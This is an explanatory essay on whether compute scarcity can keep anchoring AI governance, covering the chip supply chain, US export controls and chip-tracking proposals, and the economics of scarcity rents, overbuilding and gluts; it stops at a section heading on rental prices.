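# Will compute scarcity last long enough to anchor AI governance?

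## What does compute-based oversight depend on?

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Compute governance is the attempt to oversee AI through that one input, with a government counting chips, deciding who may buy or rent them, or attaching legal duties to their use in large quantities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest account of the idea. It starts from the fact that chips are physical objects and two users cannot both have the same capacity at once, whereas data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of an AI system, are information that anyone with a copy can pass on almost for free.

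Many plans for AI oversight rely on four properties of the chips used for advanced AI: they are physical, they are hard to get, they come from very few suppliers, and they are needed in large numbers. Being physical would not help much without the other three. Each of those three could change, and there is no reason to expect them all to change at the same time. Fabs (factories that make semiconductor chips) can expand, rival suppliers can appear, and better algorithms can get the same result from fewer chips.

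### From chip design to the renter

An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI work. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, an American company. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95 per cent. BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, puts it at about 70 per cent. The exact share is uncertain, but both estimates make Nvidia the market leader. Its main rival in design is Google, which has mostly rented out its own chips, called TPUs, through its cloud service.

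Nvidia and Google both send their chip designs to TSMC in Taiwan for manufacture. IAPS estimates that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's leading-edge logic chips, which perform calculations rather than store data. If Google took half of Nvidia's customers, the market for chip design would be far more competitive, but TSMC would still make nearly all leading-edge logic chips.

TSMC in turn depends on lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, builds the most advanced ones, which use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Sastry and colleagues note that EUV took several decades and billions of dollars to develop. They also report a minority view that a fab could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron, SCREEN and Advantest supply much of the other equipment.

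A finished processor needs fast memory beside it to be useful for AI. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked memory chips, and three companies make nearly all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. SK Hynix has led in recent years. Packaging joins the memory stacks and the processor on a shared base. TSMC dominates this step as well, at least for the most advanced chips.

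The packaged chips go into servers, and the servers into data centres. The supply chain is somewhat less concentrated at this stage, though still more than one might expect. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and that the United States hosted around 75 per cent of high-performance AI compute in 2025. They estimate that a large American data centre typically takes 24 months to go from project approval to running chips. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, and by December 2025 the site was running an estimated 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips.

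Most AI developers rent the chips they train on by the hour from a cloud provider, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business outside China. A regulator who wants to act on compute can therefore choose between a step in the supply chain with one firm, a step with a handful of firms, and the many customers at the end. The steps with few firms are possible chokepoints, meaning steps that a government or supplier can deny to a user who has no good substitute.

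### Which levers exist, and which are law

Governments have used export controls more than any other tool. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell advanced AI chips, and the machines for making them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, issues the licences and has both tightened and loosened its policy. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, moved certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, from presumed refusal to case-by-case review. The conditions cap a product's shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive. They also forbid diverting foundry capacity that would otherwise serve American users, which would matter little unless that capacity were scarce. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports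 that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped. Its interim chief executive gave no reason, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

American chip controls now depend on where a buyer's parent company is based as well as where the chips are going. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026), a note for exporters, describes guidance of May 2026 under which subsidiaries of Chinese firms need a licence for advanced chips wherever they operate. But this guidance still let a Chinese developer rent chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that supplies a significant volume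 of compute to firms with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned firms that meet reporting duties. Finally, it narrows the ways a fab or packaging company can show that an advanced chip it makes for certain foreign designers falls outside the controls.

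Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a small cluster by the standards of Abilene.

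Congress may go further by adding three export-control measures to the annual defence bill, a move in July that Chow (2026) described in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which are one generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, writes that the measures needed no further approval to be added to the bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the bill.

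A compute threshold applies to AI developers rather than chip sellers. It is the amount of training compute, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a developer has certain legal duties. The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Their developers must report safety test results and serious incidents, among other things. In the United States, Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California has since used the 10^26 threshold in a law on frontier models that took effect in January 2026.

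Sastry and colleagues argue that cloud providers should check their customers much as banks do, because a regulator who knows where chips are and who owns them still knows little about who is using them or for what. Under the fuller version of their proposal, a provider would verify the identity of each large customer and report very large computing jobs to the authorities. Executive Order 14110 called for something similar for foreign customers, but that provision was lost when the order was repealed. The requirements in place in late 2026 are narrower. The November rule requires data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate whether anyone in an arms-embargoed country owns or controls their customers. Data centres that were already serving such firms above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule is meant to keep compute from Chinese companies,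 and it does not require providers to detect whether an American customer is training a dangerous model.

A chip registry would record who holds each AI chip, and location checks would test whether the chip is where the record puts it. Sastry and colleagues proposed an international registry, but no government has set one up. Location checks are closer to becoming law, because the Chip Security Act is another of the three measures under negotiation for the defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the methods the draft would allow: facility inspections, company attestations, or signals from the chip itself. The usual design for chip signals relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message and times the chip's answer. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond,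 so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less puts the chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres of cable away.

Whether this would work at scale is in dispute. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. He has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on the word of one of the bill's supporters. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, identifies weaknesses in the text of the March 2026 draft. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to require any mechanism, and could settle for "periodic" audits, which an owner hiding violations might anticipate. The proposal still has serious backing. *Tracking AI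 Chips*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, assesses location checks as a way to enforce export controls that large-scale smuggling has undermined.

International limits on compute exist only as ideas. BlueDot describes a treaty that would prohibit training runs above a certain size, which the parties could police by looking for large clusters of chips. It also mentions a yearly cap on the world's chip production. Sastry and colleagues consider physical limits on how many chips an owner can network together, and systems that require several parties to consent before a large training run starts. Some of these would need new controls inside the chips, which nobody has tested at scale, and all of them would need at least the United States and China to agree. For comparison, BlueDot cites the Limited Test Ban Treaty on nuclear weapons, which came in 1963, almost two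 decades after the first bomb.

In late 2026, the law on compute consists mostly of American export controls, with their customer checks, and a few thresholds. More ambitious measures are further from becoming law.

### The four properties that make compute governable

Sastry and colleagues attribute the appeal of all these levers to four properties of compute. One is detectability, which comes from size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, one of their examples, draws more than 25 megawatts excluding cooling, and such a facility needs permits, a grid connection and a building that satellites can see. The Abilene site had passed 200 megawatts less than two years after they wrote. They acknowledge that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and that finding the building does not reveal what is running in it.

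Excludability means that the holder of a chip can keep others from using it. Developers must either have the hardware they compute on or rent it from someone who can always cut off their access. No one can keep others from using data and algorithms in this way once they are published. The US government, for example, tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

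Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips, and each chip has a rated speed, memory and communication bandwidth. A legislature can therefore write 10^25 FLOP or 12 million units of processing performance into a rule. Talent, the human input to AI, has no similar measures, and they rate it low on quantifiability.

Supply chain concentration means that only a few companies make up the chain from ASML to Nvidia. It strengthens the other three properties, because a government that wants to count chips or withhold them can begin with a few factories and their records. Sastry and colleagues compared compute with data, algorithms, talent and finished models, and only compute scored high on all four properties. They add that the supply chain could change.

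### Three conditions, and the trends against them

These properties make control possible, but its effectiveness depends on other conditions. In the same work, Sastry and colleagues say compute governance is more effective when reaching a given level of capability takes a large amount of compute, when each unit of compute is expensive, and when using a large amount of compute requires a large data centre.

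Their own figures show how these fit together. The money a developer needs for a training run is roughly

cost = operations needed × price per operation.

They assume an H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second, achieves 30 per cent of that in practice and rents for about $5.60 an hour. At those rates, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs about $520 million. (They put the cost at no less than $100 million, but the same inputs give that figure for GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 FLOP.) To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 43,000 chips running at once, which draw around 55 megawatts. Very few organisations can pay for such a run, and none could easily hide the site. A run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth of these resources, including about $52 million and 4,300 chips.

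Sastry and colleagues expected long-run trends to weaken all three conditions slowly. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given capability, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. New training methods that need less communication between chips could let a developer split one run across several smaller sites, each harder to detect. They therefore expected a fixed level of capability to become cheaper to reach and somewhat harder to govern each year, though they did not claim to know how far the trends would go. They also expected the most capable models of any given year to keep needing more compute than the last, so a regulator concerned only with the leading models would lose much less than one trying to keep a particular capability from becoming widely available. Compute-based oversight misses some models in any case. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the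 shapes of proteins better than human experts, took less than 10^23 FLOP to train.

### Shortage, supplier concentration and scale requirement

How long compute can anchor oversight depends partly on why it is expensive. Chips may cost a lot to make. The seller may have so few rivals that it can charge a large margin. Or there may be too few chips to meet demand, so buyers bid up the price. New factories reliably fix only the shortage, and may not reduce the seller's power to charge a large margin.

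IAPS runs the reasons together. It calls compute scarce and concentrated in the same breath, and as evidence of scarcity it observes that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times what one did five years earlier, after inflation. But the newer GPU also does far more work, and a company with 80 per cent or more of its market can hold prices up even when every customer gets a delivery date. The price alone does not settle which of these is at work. (Better evidence on how scarce compute is at the end of 2026 comes from waiting times, rental rates and order books.)

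Three conditions therefore need watching separately. A shortage exists when buyers want more compute than is available at a price that covers its full cost, meaning running costs, recovery of the money invested and a normal return on it. Supplier concentration exists when one or a few firms or countries control a necessary step in chip production. The scale requirement is the amount of compute needed to reach a given AI capability. It is the first of Sastry and colleagues' conditions, and it creates the need for the large data centre they describe as long as developers cannot easily spread a training run over many sites.

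A shortage affects the price in the cost equation, and a scale requirement affects the number of operations. Supplier concentration can also raise the price, but it matters for oversight mainly because it affects who can refuse a sale, which the equation doesn't include.

Suppose that TSMC and its customers overbuild, and that a few years from now AI chips sit idle in half the world's data centres, with rental prices that barely cover electricity and upkeep. The shortage would be over, but TSMC would still have made all of those chips, using ASML's machines. If Taiwan and the United States refused a country's next order, that country could not get chips as good from any other fab, however far prices had fallen. But the glut would make it much easier for that country to rent or quietly buy some of the idle chips.

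## Why do profits from scarcity usually attract new supply?

When something is scarce, existing suppliers earn more than it cost them to provide, which gives others a reason to provide it too. The English economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics*, first published in 1890, compared this process to a spring-loaded valve. If investors expect a new machine to earn more than its wear and tear plus normal interest on its cost, the valve opens and new machines come in. If they expect less, the valve stays shut and the stock of machines shrinks as old ones wear out.

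Some profits last without attracting new supply, either because nobody can add any or because someone prevents others from adding it. The AI chip business of late 2026 earns several kinds of profit at once.

### Quasi-rent, land rent and monopoly profit

Once a firm has bought a machine, the purchase price no longer affects what the machine earns. Its earnings depend on demand for its output and on how many similar machines there are. Marshall called the machine's earnings above its running costs a quasi-rent, because they behave like the rent of land for as long as the number of machines cannot change.

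Land earns a true rent because its supply never grows, however much tenants offer. A monopolist's profit can also last, but in that case supply could grow if the monopolist didn't hold it back or keep rivals out.

Marshall illustrated the range with a parable. A meteor shower drops a few thousand stones harder than diamond in one place, and no more can be found. The owners' income depends only on the number of stones and industry's demand for them, so it is pure rent. If more stones lie scattered over public ground, people will search until the likely find only just covers the cost of searching, and in the long run that cost governs the price. If the stones are brittle and anyone can quickly get more from an endless store at a steady cost, the price stays close to that cost, because even a small rise in price brings in many more stones.

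AI chips are closest to Marshall's case between these extremes, in which the stones wear out and people can replace them only slowly. For Marshall, income from equipment is a quasi-rent over any period too short to build more of it and bring it into full use. If a new fab takes two years, high profits over the next six months are quasi-rents and are little guide to profits in 2032.

The parable also helps distinguish scarcity from monopoly. Marshall argued that if a single authority owned every stone but worked each one as hard as was profitable, the price would be the same as if many competing owners held them. The authority would earn a scarcity rent, but it would earn a monopoly profit only if it left stones idle to push up the price. So a large market share does not by itself show that a company is earning a monopoly profit.

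### What an hour on a chip has to earn

Consider an AI chip that costs $50,000 installed and lasts five years. The figures are illustrative. Its owner needs a return of 10 per cent a year, spends $3,000 a year on electricity and upkeep, and rents it out for 7,008 hours a year, which is 80 per cent of the time. To recover the $50,000 with interest, the owner needs the same yearly payment that a lender would charge on a five-year loan:

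50,000 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 1.10^−5) ≈ $13,190.

With running costs added, the chip has to bring in about $16,190 a year, or $2.31 for each hour rented, to cover its full cost. The running cost alone is about $0.43 an hour.

| Hourly rent | Quasi-rent per hour | Rent minus full cost | What investors and owners do |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $4.57 | +$2.69 | Investors want more chips |
| $2.31 | $1.88 | 0 | Owners replace chips as they wear out |
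| $1.00 | $0.57 | −$1.31 | Owners keep chips running but buy no more at $50,000 |
| $0.43 | 0 | −$1.88 | Owners are on the point of switching off |

At $5 an hour the quasi-rent is about $4.57, but only the $2.69 above full cost attracts new supply. The other $1.88 covers the cost of the chip. An owner clears about $32,000 a year at this price, and two years of that income repays the chip with more than 10 per cent interest, even if the rent then falls to running cost. Investors can therefore reasonably buy into a boom they expect to end, provided they get their chips soon.

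In a glut, capacity exceeds what buyers want at a price that covers full cost. Rents can then fall a long way before any compute is shut down. At $1 an hour, the chip's owner loses money on the investment but would lose more by switching it off. Marshall observed that an industry can stay fairly active for a year or more while earning little beyond its out-of-pocket costs, but that production tends to stop sharply once the price no longer covers them. Bankruptcy does not change this much, because the chip keeps running under a new owner. At $1 an hour, a chip with five years left is worth about $15,000, and a buyer who pays the failed owner that price earns a normal 10 per cent return.

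These numbers depend heavily on the chip's five-year life. If the chip is obsolete after three years, the full cost rises to about $3.30 an hour, and renting it out at $3, which looked profitable, loses money. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of whether AI investment is a financial bubble, warn that useful lives may shorten if model designs change or if developers switch to more efficient hardware for running models.

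### Who collects the profit

The company that rents out the chip may not keep the $2.69. If rental companies expected to get $5 an hour for five years, they would pay up to about $121,000 for a chip and still earn their 10 per cent. The chip designer could raise its price towards that figure, and its suppliers could then ask for a share. Profits from a shortage tend to move towards the step in the supply chain that is hardest to expand, and they encourage new building most at that step.

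Nvidia has collected a good deal of the profits from scarcity. For the three months to 25 October 2026, it reported revenue of $115.8 billion and operating income of $77.5 billion, or about 67 per cent of revenue. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of what it sells, was 74.8 per cent. Part of this is a return on years of research spending. As for the rest, Wang and Chen attribute what they call bottleneck rents in AI hardware to a mixture of causes: demand greater than supply, limits on manufacturing, the cost to customers of switching, and the software built around particular chips. More factories would remove only the first two. Even in a glut, a developer whose programs are written for Nvidia's chips would still pay something to avoid rewriting them.

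Nvidia's accounts do not show the size of each part, but they do not look like those of a firm holding back output. Revenue doubled in a year, while the gross margin rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing, though higher component prices may explain part of that rise. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 per cent in the following quarter, which would be consistent with suppliers taking a larger share, but one quarter's forecast is weak evidence.

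TSMC had a gross margin of 66.4 per cent and an operating margin of 58.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Its chairman, C. C. Wei, said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, according to 郑 (2026) in the Yicai article *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. So at least part of TSMC's profit is a quasi-rent, and TSMC is spending heavily on the capacity that would eventually reduce it. It plans capital spending of $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026. It is building or equipping about 20 fabs at once, compared with the usual four or five, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. Expansion has already reduced its profitability slightly. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the quarter's dip in gross margin to larger shipments from TSMC's newest manufacturing process,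 which is still in its early, less profitable stage.

Another part of TSMC's profit looks more durable. *Possible Futures for Cloud Cost Models* (2025) estimates that a single fab costs between $5 billion and more than $20 billion. A newcomer with the money would still lack TSMC's experience. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip-making project called TeraFab. TSMC is in talks with them about using its capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any plant they share, and in that case new fabs would not add a new supplier.

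Memory makers' profits are harder to classify. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, describes a historic surge in memory prices, including HBM prices. New memory fabs can end such a surge. But HBM has only three main producers, each large enough to notice that its own expansion lowers the price it gets.

Companies that rent out chips face the most open competition. Anyone with money, a site with power and a place in the queue for chips can join them, so most of what they earn above full cost is a quasi-rent. The same scenario analysis cites Meta and xAI, which bought large fleets of chips before memory prices rose and have since begun to sell computing time to others. If higher memory prices raised the installed cost of the example chip to $65,000, a new entrant would need about $2.88 an hour to break even. Existing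 owners would need only $2.31, an advantage of more than 50 cents an hour that would last until their chips wore out.

### Why builders overshoot

Profits from scarcity can quickly prompt companies to invest in new supply, but that supply arrives slowly because of lead time, the delay between deciding to add capacity and having it in use. In October 2026 TSMC announced an additional fab in Tainan for its 3-nanometre process, with mass production due to begin in the first half of 2028, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, an account of the company's call with investors. That is 15 to 20 months from announcement to mass production for an experienced company building in a city where it already has fabs.

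Economists use the cobweb model to describe markets with such delays. Producers decide to make more because today's price is high. By the time the extra output arrives, other producers have done the same and the price drops. They all cut back, and after another delay there is a shortage again. Nicholas Kaldor named the model in 1934 after the path these steps trace on a graph of supply and demand. In the simplest version, the swings shrink if buyers respond to price more strongly than producers do, and grow if producers respond more strongly.

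Suppose the world has 100 units of compute, but buyers want 130 at a price that covers full cost. Builders expect demand to double every year for three years, so they plan to expand capacity at the same rate.

| | Now | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Demand if it doubles yearly | 130 | 260 | 520 | 1,040 |
| Demand if it grows 70% a year | 130 | 221 | 376 | 639 |

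If the builders are right, the shortage persists, and demand in the third year exceeds capacity by 240 units. If demand instead grows by 70 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary in almost any other industry, a fifth of the capacity is idle by then. Demand would match capacity if it grew by about 83 per cent a year.

The middle columns show why builders might not correct the mistake in time. With a two-year lead time, they order capacity for the third year at the end of the first. At that point buyers want 221 units and only 200 exist, so the market still looks short. The surplus first appears a year later, after they have placed those orders.

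How long the glut lasts depends on how fast demand grows. If nobody added more capacity and demand kept rising by 70 per cent a year, it would use up the idle fifth in about five months. If growth slowed to 20 per cent, this would take about 15 months. In the faster case, builders who had stopped ordering when rents fell would then face another shortage, and new capacity would take two years to arrive.

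In a well-known 1961 objection to the cobweb model, John Muth argued that producers who lived through a few such cycles would learn to anticipate them. TSMC and the memory makers have lived through some, but they can still overbuild, because each has to guess both future demand and how much its rivals are building, and they can all guess wrong at once. Orders can also overstate demand. Wang and Chen point out that customers may order more than they need during a shortage and cancel when supply recovers, so some of the revenue proves temporary. They caution investors against treating scarcity rents as permanent.

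*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* identifies capacity due for delivery in 2028 and 2029 as the most exposed to losses. Investors make the final decisions on that capacity in 2026. This is a scenario rather than a forecast, but it follows the same pattern as the example, because companies are committing money while memory is expensive and chips are scarce, and will learn two or three years later what the capacity is worth.

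### What can delay new supply

High profits do not always lead firms to build new capacity right away. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), explain why a firm may reasonably wait even when it expects to earn more than its full cost. A firm that makes an investment it cannot undo gives up the chance to learn more before deciding.

Suppose the $50,000 chip rents for $2.60 an hour this year, and from next year rents for either $4.20 or $1 permanently, with equal odds. The expected rent is $2.60 in every year, which is above the full cost of $2.31, so a chip bought today is worth about $7,700 more than its price. But a buyer who waits a year will know the new rent before deciding. If it is $4.20, a new chip will be worth about $50,200 more than it costs. If it is $1, the buyer won't buy and will lose nothing. Half of $50,200, discounted by a year, is about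 $22,800, so waiting is worth more than the $7,700 gained by buying now.

Waiting is less attractive in a severe shortage, because the buyer gives up a year of high rent. If the chip rented for $5 in the first year, buying it at once would be worth about $23,000, slightly more than waiting. High rents this year give a fab builder less reason to hurry, since a fab ordered today will open too late to earn them. But a builder who waits for certainty will open even later, and a competitor may have taken the customers by then. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business opportunities to others. For TSMC, the fear of losing customers seems to outweigh the value of waiting.

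Large suppliers have another reason to build less than high prices would justify. Imagine that one company owned all 100 units of compute and earned $5 an hour on each. If it added 10 units and the rent fell to $4.50, it would make about $22 an hour above full cost on the new units but lose $50 an hour on the old ones. A newcomer adding the same 10 units would make the $22 without the loss, because it has no old units. The single owner therefore earns more by not building, as long as it can keep newcomers out. Three or four owners would have a weaker incentive to hold back, but they would still have one, even without any agreement between them. TSMC's 20 fabs are evidence that holding back was not its main policy in 2026. But a supplier that was unsure about demand would build cautiously, as would one that wanted to protect its margins, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which was which.

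A shortage can also last because demand grows as compute gets cheaper. Economists call this a rebound, or the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency increases total use of a resource. Suppose a better model halves the compute needed for a task and so halves the price. Total compute use rises by half if customers then order three times as many tasks, but falls by a quarter if they order only one and a half times as many.

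Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, give a reason to expect the stronger response. In their model, a few large AI developers sell the use of their models to many smaller firms, which build AI agents for particular jobs. When the price falls, these firms redesign their agents to reason for longer, keep more material in memory and call on more tools, so each job uses more compute. Zhang and Zhang prove that, under fairly general conditions, total demand for compute then rises by a larger proportion than the price falls, so the industry's revenue also rises. In their simulation, the mechanism works as the equations predict, but they say the simulation adds no new mechanisms, and it does not measure how real customers behave. Firms will also eventually stop redesigning their agents, once longer reasoning no longer improves the result enough to be worth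 even a low price.

Rebound can keep chips in use even during a glut. In the overshoot example, buyers want 639 units at a rent that covers full cost. As owners of idle chips cut their rents, customers will find uses for some of those chips, and if demand is responsive enough, nearly all 800 units could be in use, though their owners would still be losing money. A data centre full of working chips is therefore weak evidence that compute is scarce, unless the rent also covers full cost.

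### Can a fixed stock of compute stay valuable?

So far the threat to scarcity profits has come from new construction. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks whether compute would keep its scarcity value if nobody built more. The answer depends on what kind of limit compute places on production.

Song's basic model contains an automated good, which AI makes ever cheaper to produce, a good in fixed supply, such as land, and a third good that stands for everything else and serves as money. The total rent on the fixed good is

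(β/γ) × (M − qX),

where M is the economy's total stock of the third good, qX is how much of it goes into producing the automated good, and β/γ is the weight people put on the fixed good relative to the third. As AI gets more productive, q falls. Land rents rise only if X, the quantity of the automated good, grows more slowly than q falls. If people respond to cheap AI services by using so many more that total spending on them increases, land rents go down. Rebound is again what decides the outcome.

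An extension of the model brings in compute, in two versions. In one, producers combine a fixed stock of chips with other resources:

X = A × K^η × Z^(1−η).

Here K is the stock of chips, Z is the other resources, A is productivity, and η is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much chips contribute. Demand for the output does not grow, so as productivity rises, producers need fewer other resources to meet it. Competition keeps the chips' earnings, or rent, in a constant ratio to what producers spend on those resources, so the rent shrinks too. With η at 0.35, the value in Song's simulation, a tenfold rise in productivity cuts the rent by about 97 per cent. Over the whole simulation, the rent falls from 64.28 to almost zero, in an economy whose total resources are 1,000. Scarcity therefore stops supporting the price of compute even though no new chips are built.

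In the other version, compute caps how much of the automated good producers can supply. Buyers who want more bid against each other, and the owners of compute collect the difference between the price and the cost of production as rent. Higher productivity lowers that cost but does not allow new suppliers to enter. The rent persists as long as the cap limits production, and in the simulation it increases from 445.50 to 606.53. The simulated economy is invented, so only the directions of its results carry over to the real one.

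Developers who run AI models for customers describe something close to this second version. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) calls the shortage of hardware a hard cap on the number of requests the world can serve. But it also argues that, when the supply of silicon is finite, better software is the only way to serve more. A cap that software can raise is less strict than the one in Song's model, which has to stay finite and binding however productive AI becomes. The rent on a fixed stock of chips would depend on whether the number of requests each chip can handle grows faster than the number customers want to make.

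Song's results rest on several assumptions. Producers of the automated good can enter freely, so they earn no profit. People value the fixed good and the third good according to logarithmic functions, which makes the rent formula exact. Every use of the automated good takes up some capacity, unlike a copy of a program. The version in which the rent vanishes also holds demand constant, an assumption that Zhang and Zhang's argument directly challenges. In both versions, no one can build more compute. Song acknowledges that if high rents lead to construction, the fixed supply becomes variable and the predictions about price no longer follow.

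The model also leaves out market power. A dominant supplier could keep prices above cost after the scarcity rent has gone. Song adds that owning compute may bring control over who gets access to it even when the rent is zero, and that studying this would require a model in which owners act strategically.

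## How scarce is AI compute at the end of 2026?

In early December 2026, compute was easier to rent than in September but still scarce. Rents for Nvidia's newest chips had dropped from their autumn peak, and some owners were looking for customers. Even so, short-term rents were about twice the cost of owning and running the chips.

### How the bottleneck moved

*American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, a May 2026 report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), traces the shortage along the supply chain. In 2023, packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory, was one of the constraints on chip supply. TSMC has since added a lot of packaging capacity. The packaging shortage was easing by 2026, but it still reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip output from four million to three million.

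In 2024 and 2025 the usual limit on AI compute was electricity for data centres. TSMC's 3-nanometre lines ran at about 70 per cent of capacity in early 2025, but by late 2025 they were running near or above 100 per cent, partly because TSMC put off maintenance. Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and Google's seventh-generation TPU both use this process, so the newest AI chips compete for the same capacity.

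The limit did not change for every company at once. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that theirs had moved from power to chips. CNAS adds that one bottleneck can help cause the next. A company that expects a power shortage orders fewer chips, so chip makers see less reason to expand, and there are too few chips when the power arrives.

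For a while AI companies could get more wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, by outbidding smartphone makers. But AI compute production was more than tripling each year, and on some lines it began to reach the limit of TSMC's total capacity. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more, and TSMC turned them down. Customers had booked all of TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity through 2028, and all of a planned fourth fab in Arizona before construction began.

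Memory ran short at about the same time. A gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, so making more HBM leaves less capacity for other memory. Each new AI chip also carries more HBM than the one before. Some DRAM prices rose by more than 600 per cent in 2025, and flash storage prices by more than 300 per cent. CNAS cites forecasts that the memory shortage would shrink the world's PC market by 11 per cent in 2026 and its smartphone market by 13 per cent. Meta said it would keep some older data centres running longer because it could not get new servers fast enough.

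### Why chip makers had built too little

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and spending on AI chips took off soon after. Yet TSMC and the main memory makers invested less in 2023 and in 2024 than they had in 2022. A new fab takes two to four years to build, so those decisions largely determined how many chips the world could make in 2026.

Chip makers had reasons to be careful about expanding. Early in the pandemic, carmakers and electronics firms cancelled chip orders, and by the time their sales recovered, other customers had taken the capacity. Carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion in 2021, with nearly finished cars sitting on factory lots because they lacked parts worth a few dollars. Customers responded by ordering the same chips twice to be sure of getting them. The chip makers mistook the duplicate orders for real demand, expanded, and were left with idle capacity and heavy losses.

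The memory industry had over 20 significant producers in the 1990s and has three main ones today, largely because repeated gluts bankrupted the rest. The survivors were losing money on memory in 2023 and 2024, so they cut their spending on new fabs and were then slow to prevent a shortage.

In November 2025 TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, put demand at about three times what TSMC could make. That ratio probably overstates the gap, because orders are an unreliable guide to demand in a shortage, as they were in 2021. Wei has also said that he is "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real and that careless expansion would be a disaster for the company. TSMC reserves some capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices.

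CNAS's policy case depends on scarcity. It argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies, which is true only while chips are short. Many of the people it cites are chief executives, who may gain from talk of scarcity. The investment figures are harder to dispute, since they come mostly from company accounts. CNAS's description of the factories as full also agrees with *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), which in May put DRAM fabs at above 90 per cent of capacity and forecast that 3-nanometre lines would exceed 100 per cent in the second half of the year. This agreement is weaker evidence because the two sources are not fully independent. Nishball, Patel and Cheang write for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm whose data CNAS also uses.

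### What rents did up to the autumn

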